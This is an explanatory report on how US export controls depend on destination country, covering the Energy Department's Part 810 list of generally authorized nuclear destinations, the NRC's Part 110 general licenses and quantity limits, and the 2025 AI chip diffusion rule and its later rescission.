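# Country Lists in US Nuclear Export Authorizations and the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

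## How export permission can depend on the destination country

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain goods or knowledge abroad. Most cover things with both civilian and military uses. Some of the knowledge used to build a power reactor also applies to making plutonium, and the chips that train a chatbot can also train a model for a foreign army. Governments want to allow some of this trade and stop the rest. One simple way to do this is a destination-based control, in which the strictness of the rule depends on the country the item is going to.

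For decades, US permission for civil nuclear exports has depended on the destination country. The Department of Energy keeps a list of countries to which US companies may send most nuclear technology without applying first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has standing permissions for exports of some nuclear materials and components. In January 2025 the Commerce Department took a similar approach to AI chips with its AI diffusion rule, which sorted destinations into three tiers, with 18 close partners at the top, countries under a US arms embargo plus Macau at the bottom, and most of the world in between. The department never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. The officials who wrote the nuclear and AI lists faced many of the same problems, including which allies to trust and how to handle goods that move on through a third country.

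### Exports, reexports and deemed exports

*§ 734.13 Export*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defines exports to include any shipment or transmission out of the United States. Emailing a blueprint abroad is therefore an export, as is shipping a crate. An item that passes through one country on its way to another is an export to the final destination, so a server sent through Singapore to Vietnam is an export to Vietnam.

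US export controls still apply after goods reach another country. If a dealer in Poland sells US-controlled chips to a buyer in Kazakhstan, that is a reexport, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The dealer needs whatever permission US law requires for Kazakhstan, even if no American takes part in the sale. In nuclear trade, a reexport is usually called a retransfer. The rules also cover some goods that have never been in the United States, because they contain enough US parts or were made with certain US technology. This matters a great deal for AI chips, since Nvidia's are made in Taiwan.

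Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export", to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, research institutions, and medical and computer firms as typical applicants for these licenses. Releases to US permanent residents and to certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt. The Energy Department applies the same idea to nuclear technology, so a country list also affects whom a US laboratory can put on a project without asking the government first.

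For years, renting out computing power through the cloud did not count as an export. The bureau concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover it and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in a third country even when shipping those chips to China would have required a license.

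### Licenses and standing permissions

When an exporter applies for an individual license, officials look at the item, the recipient and the purpose, then approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. The Energy Department's equivalent for nuclear technology is a specific authorization, which the Secretary of Energy grants.

The alternative is a standing permission, where the government decides in advance that anyone who meets the conditions may go ahead. The Energy Department calls this a general authorization, the NRC calls it a general license, and the Commerce Department calls it a license exception. The NRC's term is the confusing one, because a general license requires no application. Under the 1986 wording of the Energy Department's *10 CFR Part 810*, a general authorization takes effect "without a specific request to the Secretary".

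Standing permissions can carry obligations. For example, the AI diffusion rule's license exception for top-tier partners required the buyer to certify in writing, among other things, that it would not pass the chips to companies based outside the partner countries without the bureau's approval. Still, an exporter with a standing permission can sign a contract and ship, while one who needs a license has to wait for a decision and may be refused.

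The phrase "license required" can mislead. The 2025 diffusion rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but its exceptions allowed many exports without one. Swedish and Indian companies faced the same requirement, but a Swedish company could usually buy the chips without a license, while an Indian company could do so only in limited quantities.

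### Where it goes, who gets it and what it is for

Some export controls, called end-user controls, depend on who receives an item rather than on its destination. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, even when the company itself is located elsewhere. Sending these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany therefore requires a license, while sending them to a German-owned company there may not. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of named foreign organizations that face extra restrictions.

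An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes one such control in the November 2026 rule. Exporters need a license if they know that chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or arms-embargoed countries. The nuclear rules similarly require specific authorization for a set of sensitive activities, whatever the country.

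The exporter usually knows the destination on the day of the sale, whereas an end use is partly a promise about the future and an end user can hide behind a shell company. But destination controls are crude, because they treat an honest hospital and a smuggler's front in the same city alike. Agencies therefore combine all of these controls, and the combinations often include a country list. Both of the chip controls just described depend on where a company has its headquarters, so officials still need a list of countries to apply them.

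### Approved countries and restricted countries

The government can write such a list as a restricted-country list or an approved-country list. A restricted-country list names the countries that worry the government, and exporters need a license to sell to them but not to other countries. An approved-country list names the countries the government is comfortable with, and exporters must apply for a license to sell anywhere else.

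Restricted-country and approved-country lists differ in how they treat a country about which the government has made no decision. Tarvania, an invented example, is a small country with no weapons program and no arms embargo against it. Its one research reactor is open to international inspectors, and US officials have never decided whether to list the country. An American engineering firm wants to advise the university that runs the reactor. Because Tarvania is not on any list, the firm can start immediately under a restricted-country list but has to apply and wait under an approved-country list.

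This default matters most when officials are slow or mistaken. If they overlook a dangerous country, a restricted-country list allows the sale, whereas an approved-country list still requires the exporter to apply for permission. If they overlook a harmless country, exporters can sell to it without delay under a restricted-country list, but under an approved-country list they must wait for permission and may lose the contract. The lists probably also differ diplomatically, because adding a country to a restricted list is an open accusation, while leaving it off an approved list is less conspicuous. A government can still take offense if its neighbors are on the approved list and it is not.

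US officials have used both methods, and for nuclear technology they switched in 2015. The Department of Energy's 1986 regulation listed the destinations that needed specific authorization. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) called this "the opposite classification approach" and replaced it with the current one, which lists the destinations that are generally authorized.

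Chip controls moved the same way for a while. In October 2022 the bureau used a restricted-country list, requiring licenses for advanced chips going to China, and a year later it extended the list to other countries of concern. The diffusion rule reversed the default by requiring a license everywhere and largely excusing 18 named partners. It was a hybrid, since it kept the strict rules for arms-embargoed countries and offered smaller permissions to the many countries in between. When the rule was rescinded in November 2026, the bureau returned to a list of restricted countries, with some additions.

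### Which agency controls what

Three agencies divide the work, under two main statutes.

| Agency | What it controls | Regulation | Main statute | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Nuclear technology and assistance | 10 CFR Part 810 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954, section 57b(2) | General authorization |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear material and equipment | 10 CFR Part 110 | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | General license |
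| Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security | AI chips and many other goods with civilian and military uses | Export Administration Regulations | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | License exception |

("CFR" is the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules.)

The Energy Department's share is the least obvious because much of it is intangible "assistance", which includes training, instruction and consulting. Anyone under US jurisdiction needs authorization to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing "special nuclear material" abroad. The term means plutonium and certain kinds of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Ordinary power reactors make plutonium as they burn their fuel, so helping to design or build one abroad requires authorization. The Secretary of Energy needs the State Department's agreement to grant an authorization, and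 must also consult the NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* leaves exports controlled exclusively by the NRC or the Energy Department to those agencies. A single reactor project can therefore involve all three agencies. The NRC handles the reactor vessel, the Energy Department handles the design work and operator training, and the bureau handles any AI chips the plant's owner also wants.

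The two statutes also set different tests. Before generally authorizing a nuclear activity, the Secretary of Energy must find that it is "not inimical to the interest of the United States". The Export Control Reform Act works primarily through the Commerce Department, according to the GAO (the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor). It directs officials both to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, and to preserve American leadership in technology. Considering the cost to American industry is therefore part of the bureau's legal task.

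### Agreements, safeguards, Country Groups and chip performance

A 123 agreement, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, is a US agreement for peaceful nuclear cooperation with another country or group of countries. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material has not been used for weapons.

Country Groups are the Commerce Department's own lists, which its export rules refer to by letter and number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sets them out. Group A consists mostly of members of international export-control arrangements, and Group D of countries of concern. Some countries, such as Israel, are in both. Within Group D, D:1 stands for national security concerns, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for a US arms embargo. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are in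 D:5. The State Department decides which countries are under an arms embargo, and its list prevails if the two departments' lists differ.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Multiplying by eight gives a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 at which the diffusion rule's license requirement began. The threshold was lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area. TPP is added across chips, so a thousand H100s have a total of about 15.8 million.

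IFP points out that the measure treats work on short and long numbers as equivalent once operations are multiplied by bit length, although many AI tasks cannot make full use of the shortest numbers. By IFP's figures, Nvidia's newer GB300 scores 60,000 with 4-bit numbers and 40,000 with 8-bit numbers. Comparisons between chips of the same generation are more reliable.

### Timeline

- **1978:** Congress passes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which amends the section of the Atomic Energy Act that Part 810 implements.
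- **1986:** The Energy Department issues a version of Part 810 with a list of restricted countries.
- **2015:** The department replaces it with a list of approved countries, effective March 25.
- **January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI diffusion rule and gives exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it.
- **May 2025:** Days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it. The text stays in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury noted.
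- **November 2026:** A new rule, effective November 19, formally removes most of the diffusion rule.

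## The Energy Department's list of generally authorized destinations

The 51 entries in Appendix A to Part 810 are 50 countries, counting Taiwan, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). An American engineering company that wants to help a utility in Finland maintain its reactor can start work, then report it to the Energy Department within a month. To do the same job in India, the company needs the Secretary of Energy's approval before it starts. Finland is on the list because the Secretary has made a legal finding in advance about nuclear work there.

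### The "not inimical" finding

Every authorization requires the Secretary to find that the work is "not inimical" to US interests. When it announced the latest addition to the list, the Department of Energy (2026) paraphrased this test as "not harmful, adverse, or hostile".

Those words leave much to officials' judgment. In its 2015 rule, the Department of Energy called the choice between general and specific authorization "a matter committed to agency discretion". The Act also directs the department to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy around the world, but the department reads the Act as putting national security first.

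The Secretary makes the finding about one transaction when a company applies for a specific authorization, but makes it in advance for a whole country when granting a general authorization, without analyzing each deal or asking the foreign government for written assurances about it. The finding is therefore a prediction about contracts not yet proposed. The department defends this as a way to avoid unnecessary reviews when a country poses little or no proliferation risk (the risk that nuclear weapons will spread) and is already a known trading partner.

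The Secretary must also make these findings personally. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's main trade association, asked the department to let lower officials approve applications, and the department replied that the Act does not allow this. A specific authorization therefore needs a cabinet member's decision as well as review by four other agencies, which gives exporters good reason to care whether a country is on the list.

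### What exporters may do in a listed country

An exporter first has to work out whether Part 810 applies. The regulation covers the reactor vessel and the parts attached to it, the equipment that controls power in the core, and the parts that touch the coolant flowing through the core. It also covers most steps in making nuclear fuel. The Commerce Department regulates exports of the steam turbine that generates the electricity. Part 810 exempts uranium mining, most work on fusion reactors, published information and the results of fundamental research.

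If Part 810 does apply, a company may do the work in any listed country unless it involves one of the sensitive technologies described below. The company can design a reactor, make ordinary uranium fuel or train plant operators. Part 810 sets no limit on the size or value of the contract. The permission covers only unclassified information, and the company still needs any licenses that other agencies require. It also may not do work it knows, or has reason to know, is for designing, building or testing a nuclear explosive.

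The list also applies to people. If a US company's French subsidiary wants to show reactor designs to an Indian engineer, it needs specific authorization because India isn't on the list, even though France is. The Energy Department considers all of a person's citizenships and permanent residencies, which is stricter than the Commerce Department's practice of considering only the most recent. Commerce would treat a Russian engineer who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian for a chip export, but if the engineer had kept Russian citizenship, the Energy Department would also consider it.

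An exception allows foreign employees at US nuclear plants to receive the technology without specific authorization if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules let them move around the plant unescorted. To get that access they must go through a psychological interview, drug testing and a check of their employment history. They also have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and their employer has to report them to the department.

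### Reports after the work begins

A company must report to the department within 30 days of starting generally authorized work. The report must identify the company and the recipient, describe the work, and give its location and expected completion date. It must also include a written assurance that the recipient has agreed to limits on passing the technology on. Because the company does not need to ask permission first, the department may not learn of a deal until it receives this report.

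An application for specific authorization takes much more effort. The applicant has to disclose who owns it, what the work is worth and exactly what technology it will share. In a 2025 rule, the Department of Energy noted that small businesses had reported needing up to 40 hours of legal help for a first application. The department's 2015 estimate of three hours per filing, for reports and applications alike, looks far too low for a first application.

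The wait is also hard to predict. The department often needs written assurances from the foreign government that it will not use the technology for weapons, and the department cannot control how quickly that government replies. So in 2015 it refused to set itself a deadline in the rule. It said that with a deadline, it would have to reject an application if the assurances came late, and the company would have to start again.

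### Work that needs specific authorization everywhere

Some technology is so useful for making weapons material that the list makes no difference. An American company needs specific authorization to help any foreign country, including Britain or Japan, with the following:

- **Enrichment:** raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and some bombs rely on. The same kind of plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a weapon.
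- **Reprocessing:** treating used reactor fuel chemically, which can separate out its plutonium.
- **Plutonium fuel:** making reactor fuel that contains plutonium.
- **Heavy water:** producing a form of water that allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, so that a country can make plutonium without enriching anything.
- **Production reactors and similar systems:** building or running machines designed mainly to make plutonium or uranium-233, another material usable in weapons.

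The same requirement covers "sensitive nuclear technology", meaning unpublished information that is important for building or running an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant.

For enrichment, the recipient's government must also give written assurances and accept the equipment on terms that prevent anyone from copying it without permission. The plant may not produce uranium with more than 20 percent uranium-235, and it must have suitable security.

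The Secretary weighs ten factors for each specific authorization. Several concern the country, such as whether it has a 123 agreement and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. Others depend on the deal, including how much the technology would add to the country's capabilities and whether another supplier offers something comparable. Officials can't answer the questions about the deal for a whole country in advance, which is a good reason to keep the most dangerous technology off the general authorization even for close allies.

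A few general authorizations do not depend on the list. In a radiological emergency that threatens people near a plant, a company can notify the department and act unless the department objects within 48 hours. A company can also help an existing reactor operate safely if the country has a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but it needs the department's written approval, which should come within 45 days under the rule. Utilities wanted the safety permission to cover new reactors abroad too. The department refused because sharing information during the design and construction of a plant in an unlisted country carries a much higher proliferation risk.

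### The 2015 switch to an approved-country list

The 1986 restricted-country list named 73 countries. When the department replaced it with an approved-country list in 2015, the number of countries needing specific authorization rose by 74. An association of university export-control officers had put the increase at 77, but it based that figure on the 2013 proposal, which the department later changed. The department said the new list had 51 destinations, but the appendix it printed had 50.

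The Energy Department replaced its old list mainly because the world had changed since 1986. New countries had come into existence, which the old list authorized by default, and some governments had little ability to manage or deter weapons-related activity on their territory. The civil nuclear market had also grown in China, the Middle East and Eastern Europe, with French, Japanese, South Korean, Russian and Canadian companies competing for sales.

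The countries losing general authorization were buying very little, and the department expected little disruption because they had no civil nuclear programs and no plans for one in the near future. The department also added Croatia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, some of which were buying more, to the approved list. All five had previously needed specific authorization.

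The industry disagreed, partly because it thought the switch would insult countries that had done nothing wrong. NEI submitted 80 pages on the country classifications alone and argued that the department had not explained them well enough for anyone to comment properly. It named 14 important countries that would lose their open status and estimated the cost to the US nuclear industry at $10 million a year.

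The department adjusted NEI's figure down to $6.8 million. It estimated that the reclassification would cost about $23 million a year and bring benefits of about $43 million, which would come from the countries that moved onto the approved list. These estimates are uncertain because the department assumed that the rule would affect 20 percent of the relevant trade, and it conceded that different assumptions would produce different outcomes. More usefully, it found that the countries losing their open status made up less than 1 percent of the total market through 2030.

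Anyone with a contract already in effect in a newly unlisted country could keep working while the department considered their application, as long as they applied by August 24, 2015. The department had originally proposed a 90-day deadline but extended it to 180 days.

### What gets a country onto the list

In 2015 the department gave examples of what it considers when it lists a country:

- whether the country has a 123 agreement with the United States
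- whether it has a full-scope safeguards agreement, which puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection
- whether it has been a satisfactory partner in civil nuclear trade
- whether it belongs to the nonproliferation treaties and the international groups that support them

The 2015 regulation has no equivalent of the ten factors for deciding which countries to list, so past decisions are the best guide to how much each consideration counts.

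A 123 agreement seems to matter most in getting a country onto the list. The department added Vietnam in 2015, a few months after its agreement took effect. It added Croatia because Croatia had joined Euratom, the European nuclear community, and so came under Euratom's agreement with the United States. During the rulemaking that added Vietnam, American companies asked the department to list the Philippines and Singapore too, but it declined. Both countries later signed 123 agreements, and both are now on the list.

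A group of utilities argued for listing Chile, Jamaica, Jordan, Namibia, New Zealand, Nigeria and the Philippines because of their treaties and safeguards. The department replied that belonging to nonproliferation treaties was important but insufficient. In January 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 810* (2026) still did not list New Zealand, which few people would call a proliferation risk.

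The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026), says the list includes only countries that have 123 agreements and raise no other policy or security concerns for the US government. That is a good rule of thumb, but it doesn't explain every entry.

Thailand's and Norway's nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States had expired by the time the department finished the 2015 rule. The department dropped Thailand from the list because nobody had decided whether to renew its agreement, and did not suggest that the country had become more dangerous. It kept Norway because Norway and the United States were negotiating a renewal. So a country could stay on the list without an agreement in force if officials expected to have one soon.

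China, Russia and India have 123 agreements but have never been on the list. Several companies asked the department to reconsider in 2015, and it refused, citing the reasons it had given in 2013. India falls short on two of the department's considerations because it has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps part of its nuclear program outside international inspection. The exclusion of China and Russia is harder to explain that way, because both belong to the treaty as recognized nuclear-weapon states. France and Britain have the same status and are on the list, so having nuclear weapons does not disqualify a country. China and Russia are probably excluded because of what Morgan Lewis calls "policy or security concerns."

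In 2015 the Energy Department listed Chile and Mexico for only some activities, which it defined by reference to particular agreements that the IAEA had published. The Electric Power Research Institute wanted countries that reached similar agreements to qualify automatically, but the department preferred to decide case by case. Chile's entry still had its restriction in January 2026. Partial listing lets officials approve known projects without generally authorizing the whole country.

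**Ukraine.** The department proposed listing Ukraine before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and added it in 2015, partly because of the conflict. Ukraine's 15 reactors supplied about half its electricity and depended almost entirely on Russian fuel and services, and the US government wanted to help the country manage without them. Because technology might reach areas that the Ukrainian government did not control, the department requires companies to notify it at least ten days before starting any generally authorized work in Ukraine and to confirm the transfer within ten days afterward. If the Secretary finds that a proposed transfer would be inimical to US interests, the company must apply for specific authorization.

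South Africa's 123 agreement lapsed in 2022, but the country is still on the list, both in the January 2026 text and in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix A to Part 810* (2025) as of September 29, 2025. The department's later totals also add up only if South Africa is included. The 2015 appendix had 50 entries, and officials have since removed two countries and added three, which makes 51. The case looks like Norway's if officials expect a new agreement, but otherwise it looks inconsistent with their treatment of Thailand. The department did not mention South Africa when it announced the recent additions, so it is hard to tell whether officials expect one.

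### Changes since 2015

The list stayed the same for almost eight years. On December 29, 2022, Secretary Jennifer Granholm lifted the restriction on Mexico and removed Colombia and Egypt. The Department of Energy published the amended list in February 2023 without giving reasons for any of the three changes. Companies now had to apply to share reactor technology with Egypt but no longer had to apply to share it with Mexico.

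The next changes all added countries in Southeast Asia. Secretary Chris Wright approved the Philippines and Singapore in September 2025, which brought the total to 50, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department expands list of Part 810 "generally authorized destinations"* (2025). He approved Thailand in April 2026, 11 years after the department dropped it. The department linked these additions to President Trump's executive order that calls for promoting American nuclear exports.

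| Change | 123 agreement took effect | Secretary signed | Department published the decision | Appendix A amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico widened, Colombia and Egypt removed | Not given in the rule | December 29, 2022 | January 31, 2023 | February 8, 2023 |
| Philippines added | July 2, 2024 | September 4, 2025 | September 16, 2025 | November 24, 2025 |
| Singapore added | December 12, 2024 | September 4, 2025 | September 16, 2025 | November 24, 2025 |
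| Thailand added | July 9, 2025 | April 13, 2026 | May 14, 2026 | 2026 |

Singapore and Thailand each waited about nine months between the start of their agreements and the Secretary's decision, and the Philippines waited 14 months. An agreement therefore does not automatically put a country on the list, and may never lead to listing, as the cases of China and Russia show.

Saudi Arabia could be the next candidate for the list. Wright and the Saudi energy minister signed a nuclear cooperation agreement and a separate safeguards agreement in July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026). One American reactor company had asked the department to list Saudi Arabia more than a decade earlier. Congress has 90 days in session to block a 123 agreement before it takes effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *United States and Thailand Sign 123 Agreement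 for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation* (2025). If the agreement takes effect, the Secretary would still have to make a separate finding that general authorization for Saudi Arabia would not be inimical to US interests.

### How the department changes the list

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs Part 810, first recommends changing a country's status. If the State Department agrees and the other agencies have been consulted, the Secretary of Energy signs a determination, which changes the status. The department then publishes the determination in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and later amends Appendix A to match.

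Additions to the list affect exporters immediately. The Federal Register determination for the Philippines and Singapore made existing specific authorizations for ordinary reactor work eligible for the general authorization on the day it was issued, though companies still had to file the usual reports. When Thailand joined the list, Morgan Lewis advised companies that they could withdraw pending applications for such work and tell the department it could end their existing authorizations. The same applied to applications covering Thai employees.

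The public has no chance to comment on these changes. Federal agencies must normally invite comments on a new rule, but can skip this step if they have good cause to think it unnecessary. In both 2023 and 2025, the department said comments could not alter the amended list because the Secretary's determination had already taken effect. This is true but somewhat circular, since the department could have asked for comments before the Secretary signed. In the 2015 rulemaking, it asked for comments twice and changed several entries between its first proposal and the final rule.

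The published determinations also reveal little about the reasoning behind them. For the Philippines and Singapore, the Secretary gave the dates of the 123 agreements and referred to "the relevant factors" without listing them. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities Secretarial Determination* for Thailand is almost identical. Readers can tell that the agreements mattered, but not what other factors the Secretary considered.

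Part 810 allows the Secretary to revoke, suspend or modify any authorization, including a general one, after deciding that it has become inimical to US interests. The Secretary can also do so if an exporter fails to file its reports or makes a false statement in them. A further ground is section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, which cuts off nuclear exports to countries that commit certain violations, such as breaking their safeguards agreements.

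The official list can be out of date because the Secretary makes a determination before the list is updated. On September 29, 2025, the Code of Federal Regulations still left out the Philippines and Singapore, although the Secretary had approved both more than three weeks earlier. An exporter who relied on the Code would only have filed an unnecessary application. The delay is riskier when the department removes a country. Colombia and Egypt stayed in the printed appendix for almost six weeks after Granholm signed their removal, so a company that checked it could have wrongly concluded that it needed no permission.

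Unofficial copies, including those that companies often keep for themselves, can lag much further behind. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Officially Welcomes Singapore and the Philippines to the ‘Generally Authorized’ Club* (2025) advised exporters to update the country lists in their forms and training materials. The safest check is to read the current Appendix A on the government's site and then search the Federal Register for any newer determination.

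## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general licenses

For most nuclear technology, whether an exporter has to apply to the Energy Department depends on whether the destination country is on a single list, Appendix A. The NRC's export regulation, Part 110, instead contains a separate general license for each type of nuclear material or equipment, and the eligible countries differ from one license to the next. For example, an American supplier can send Australia a gram of plutonium-238 without applying for a license, but has to apply before sending a minor reactor part there.

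The eCFR's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* (Part 110) defines an export as a physical transfer. The NRC's lists therefore apply to shipments, and a company does not need to consult them before hiring a foreign engineer. Part 810 exempts exports that the NRC has authorized, so an exporter does not need permission from both agencies for the same item.

### Conditions on every general license

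Anyone in the United States may use a general license, and can speed up customs clearance by citing the relevant section of Part 110 on the shipping documents. Before creating a general license, the NRC must find that exports under it will not be inimical to US defense and security or pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. Each finding covers a type of item and a set of countries.

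An exporter cannot use a general license, even for an eligible country, if it knows or has reason to believe that someone will use the material illegally. The same applies to material meant for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water production or making plutonium fuel, unless a nuclear cooperation agreement already authorizes that work. The Energy Department requires specific authorization for largely the same activities, regardless of country. The general licenses for nuclear material also exclude radioactive waste.

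### The embargoed and restricted lists

Two short lists exclude countries from some or all of the general licenses. In mid-July 2026 they read as follows:

- **Embargoed destinations (section 110.28):** Cuba, Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Sudan.
- **Restricted destinations (section 110.29):** Afghanistan, Andorra, Angola, Burma (Myanmar), Djibouti, India, Israel, Libya, Pakistan and South Sudan.

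In Part 110, a country is "embargoed" if no general license covers exports to it. A company can still apply for an individual license, which the NRC calls a specific license. Restricted countries remain eligible for some general licenses, often for smaller quantities.

The NRC last changed the embargoed list in 2007 and the restricted list in 2013. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is probably why they are on the restricted list. The list also includes Andorra, Angola and Djibouti, which joined the treaty in the 1990s, so their entries may no longer serve their original purpose. Neither list includes China or Russia.

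### Uranium, plutonium and thorium

Section 110.21 covers exports of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Some of these exports can go to any country that is not embargoed, because the amounts are tiny or the material is inside a device. They include plutonium-powered cardiac pacemakers and instrument sensors containing no more than 3 grams of enriched uranium each.

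For most other small shipments, the country must also be off the restricted list. The limit is 0.001 "effective kilograms" per shipment and 0.1 per year to any one country. For plutonium and uranium-233, an effective kilogram is just a kilogram, so the limit is one gram per shipment. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, the exporter multiplies the weight by the square of the enrichment level:

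effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × (fraction of uranium-235)²

Ten kilograms of uranium at 1 percent enrichment counts as 10 × 0.01², or 0.001, which is the limit. At 5 percent the exporter can send only 400 grams, and at 20 percent, 25 grams. Because the formula squares the enrichment, doubling it cuts the allowance to a quarter, so the limit tightens quickly as uranium gets closer to weapons grade.

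The same section allows exporters to replace defective fuel that they sent under an individual license, provided the defective fuel has not been in a reactor and the buyer returns it. Exporters may also send plutonium-236 and plutonium-238, up to a gram per shipment and 100 grams a year to any one country, but only to the 47 countries that section 110.30 lists as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's members coordinate their rules for nuclear exports. They include most of Europe, but also China, Russia and Belarus.

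Source material, which section 110.22 covers, is natural or depleted uranium and thorium. It is less sensitive because it needs enrichment or time in a reactor before anyone can make a weapon from it. The limits are correspondingly higher:

- **Countries on neither list:** 10 kilograms per shipment and 1,000 kilograms a year to any one country. The yearly limit falls to 500 kilograms if the material carries conditions that the United States has agreed with Canada.
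- **Restricted countries:** 1 kilogram per shipment and 100 kilograms a year to any one country.
- **Any country that is not embargoed:** substances containing less than 0.05 percent uranium or thorium, and thorium in products such as gas-lamp mantles.

Four unusual isotopes of uranium and thorium can be exported only to members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, unless they are in small devices.

The per-shipment limits do not cap how much material can travel together. Part 110 defines a shipment as one lot from one sender to one recipient on one bill of lading, so several shipments of the same material may travel on the same plane if each has its own documents. The yearly limits probably do more to stop a country from accumulating a large stock.

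### Radioactive isotopes and heavy water

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use many of the isotopes that section 110.23 covers. Part 110 calls them byproduct material because many come from running a reactor. Exporters can send most of them to any country that is not embargoed, if their radioactivity is below set thresholds. Five isotopes, including californium-251 and curium-247, always need an individual license.

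Some isotopes have their own country limits. Exporters may send restricted countries up to one curie of americium-241 per shipment (a curie is a unit of radioactivity). They may send more if it is inside industrial control or oil-exploration equipment, up to 16 curies per device and 200 curies a year per country. This allows an oil company to send instruments to Angola or Libya without giving either country general access to the material.

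Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in luminous signs and nuclear weapons. In paints, light sources and similar products, the export limit is 10 curies per item for most countries and 40 for members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The yearly limit is 10,000 curies, or about one gram, for each country in either group.

Section 110.24 covers deuterium, the heavier form of hydrogen in heavy water, when the buyer intends to use it in a reactor. The Commerce Department handles deuterium for other purposes. Countries on neither list can receive 50 kilograms of heavy water per shipment and 1,000 kilograms a year, while restricted countries can receive 5 kilograms per shipment and 25 a year. Even 1,000 kilograms a year is far too little for a heavy-water power reactor, which can hold hundreds of tonnes.

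### Reactor components

The reactor-component license, in section 110.26, names the eligible destinations. eCFR's *General license for the export of nuclear reactor components* lists 35 as of July 20, 2026: every member of the European Union except Croatia, plus Canada, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

The license covers only the smaller parts of a reactor. It excludes the pressure vessel, the main coolant pumps, the complete control-rod system and the machines that refuel some reactors while they run. Part 110 treats each of these as if it were a reactor. The smaller parts must also be of US origin and meet one of two conditions. Either the buyer will use the part in a reactor that slows its neutrons with ordinary or heavy water, or a company in a listed country will finish or repair it for use in the United States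 or another listed country.

The license has no limit on quantity or value, but exporters may not use it to send a nearly complete reactor in pieces. It also excludes parts for research reactors that can continuously produce more than 5 megawatts of heat. Exporters have to report what they ship.

Most of the material licenses work by exclusion, so a country is eligible unless the NRC has listed it. Tarvania, the invented country that US officials have never considered, could receive 10 kilograms of natural uranium without an NRC decision about it. It could not receive a minor reactor component, because it is not on the approved list. Quantity limits probably explain the difference. Ten kilograms of natural uranium can do little harm in most places, but the NRC has set no fixed limit on components, so it has more reason to decide in advance which countries can receive them.

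The NRC's lists therefore do not rank countries from most to least trusted. The table compares six countries under the general licenses as they stood in July 2026.

| Country | Natural uranium, per shipment | Heavy water for reactors, per shipment | One gram of plutonium-238 outside a device | Minor reactor component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 10 kg | 50 kg | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | 10 kg | 50 kg | Yes | No |
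| Philippines | 10 kg | 50 kg | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 10 kg | 50 kg | No | No |
| India | 1 kg | 5 kg | No | No |
| Iran | None | None | No | No |

### An example: New Zealand and India

Suppose an American company wants to send each of its customers in New Zealand and India some natural uranium, a small reactor part and an unpublished reactor design.

A company can send half a kilogram of natural uranium to a university laboratory in India or New Zealand under a general license. A single shipment of 5 kilograms is still within the limit for New Zealand but exceeds the limit for India, so the company needs an individual license to send that much to India.

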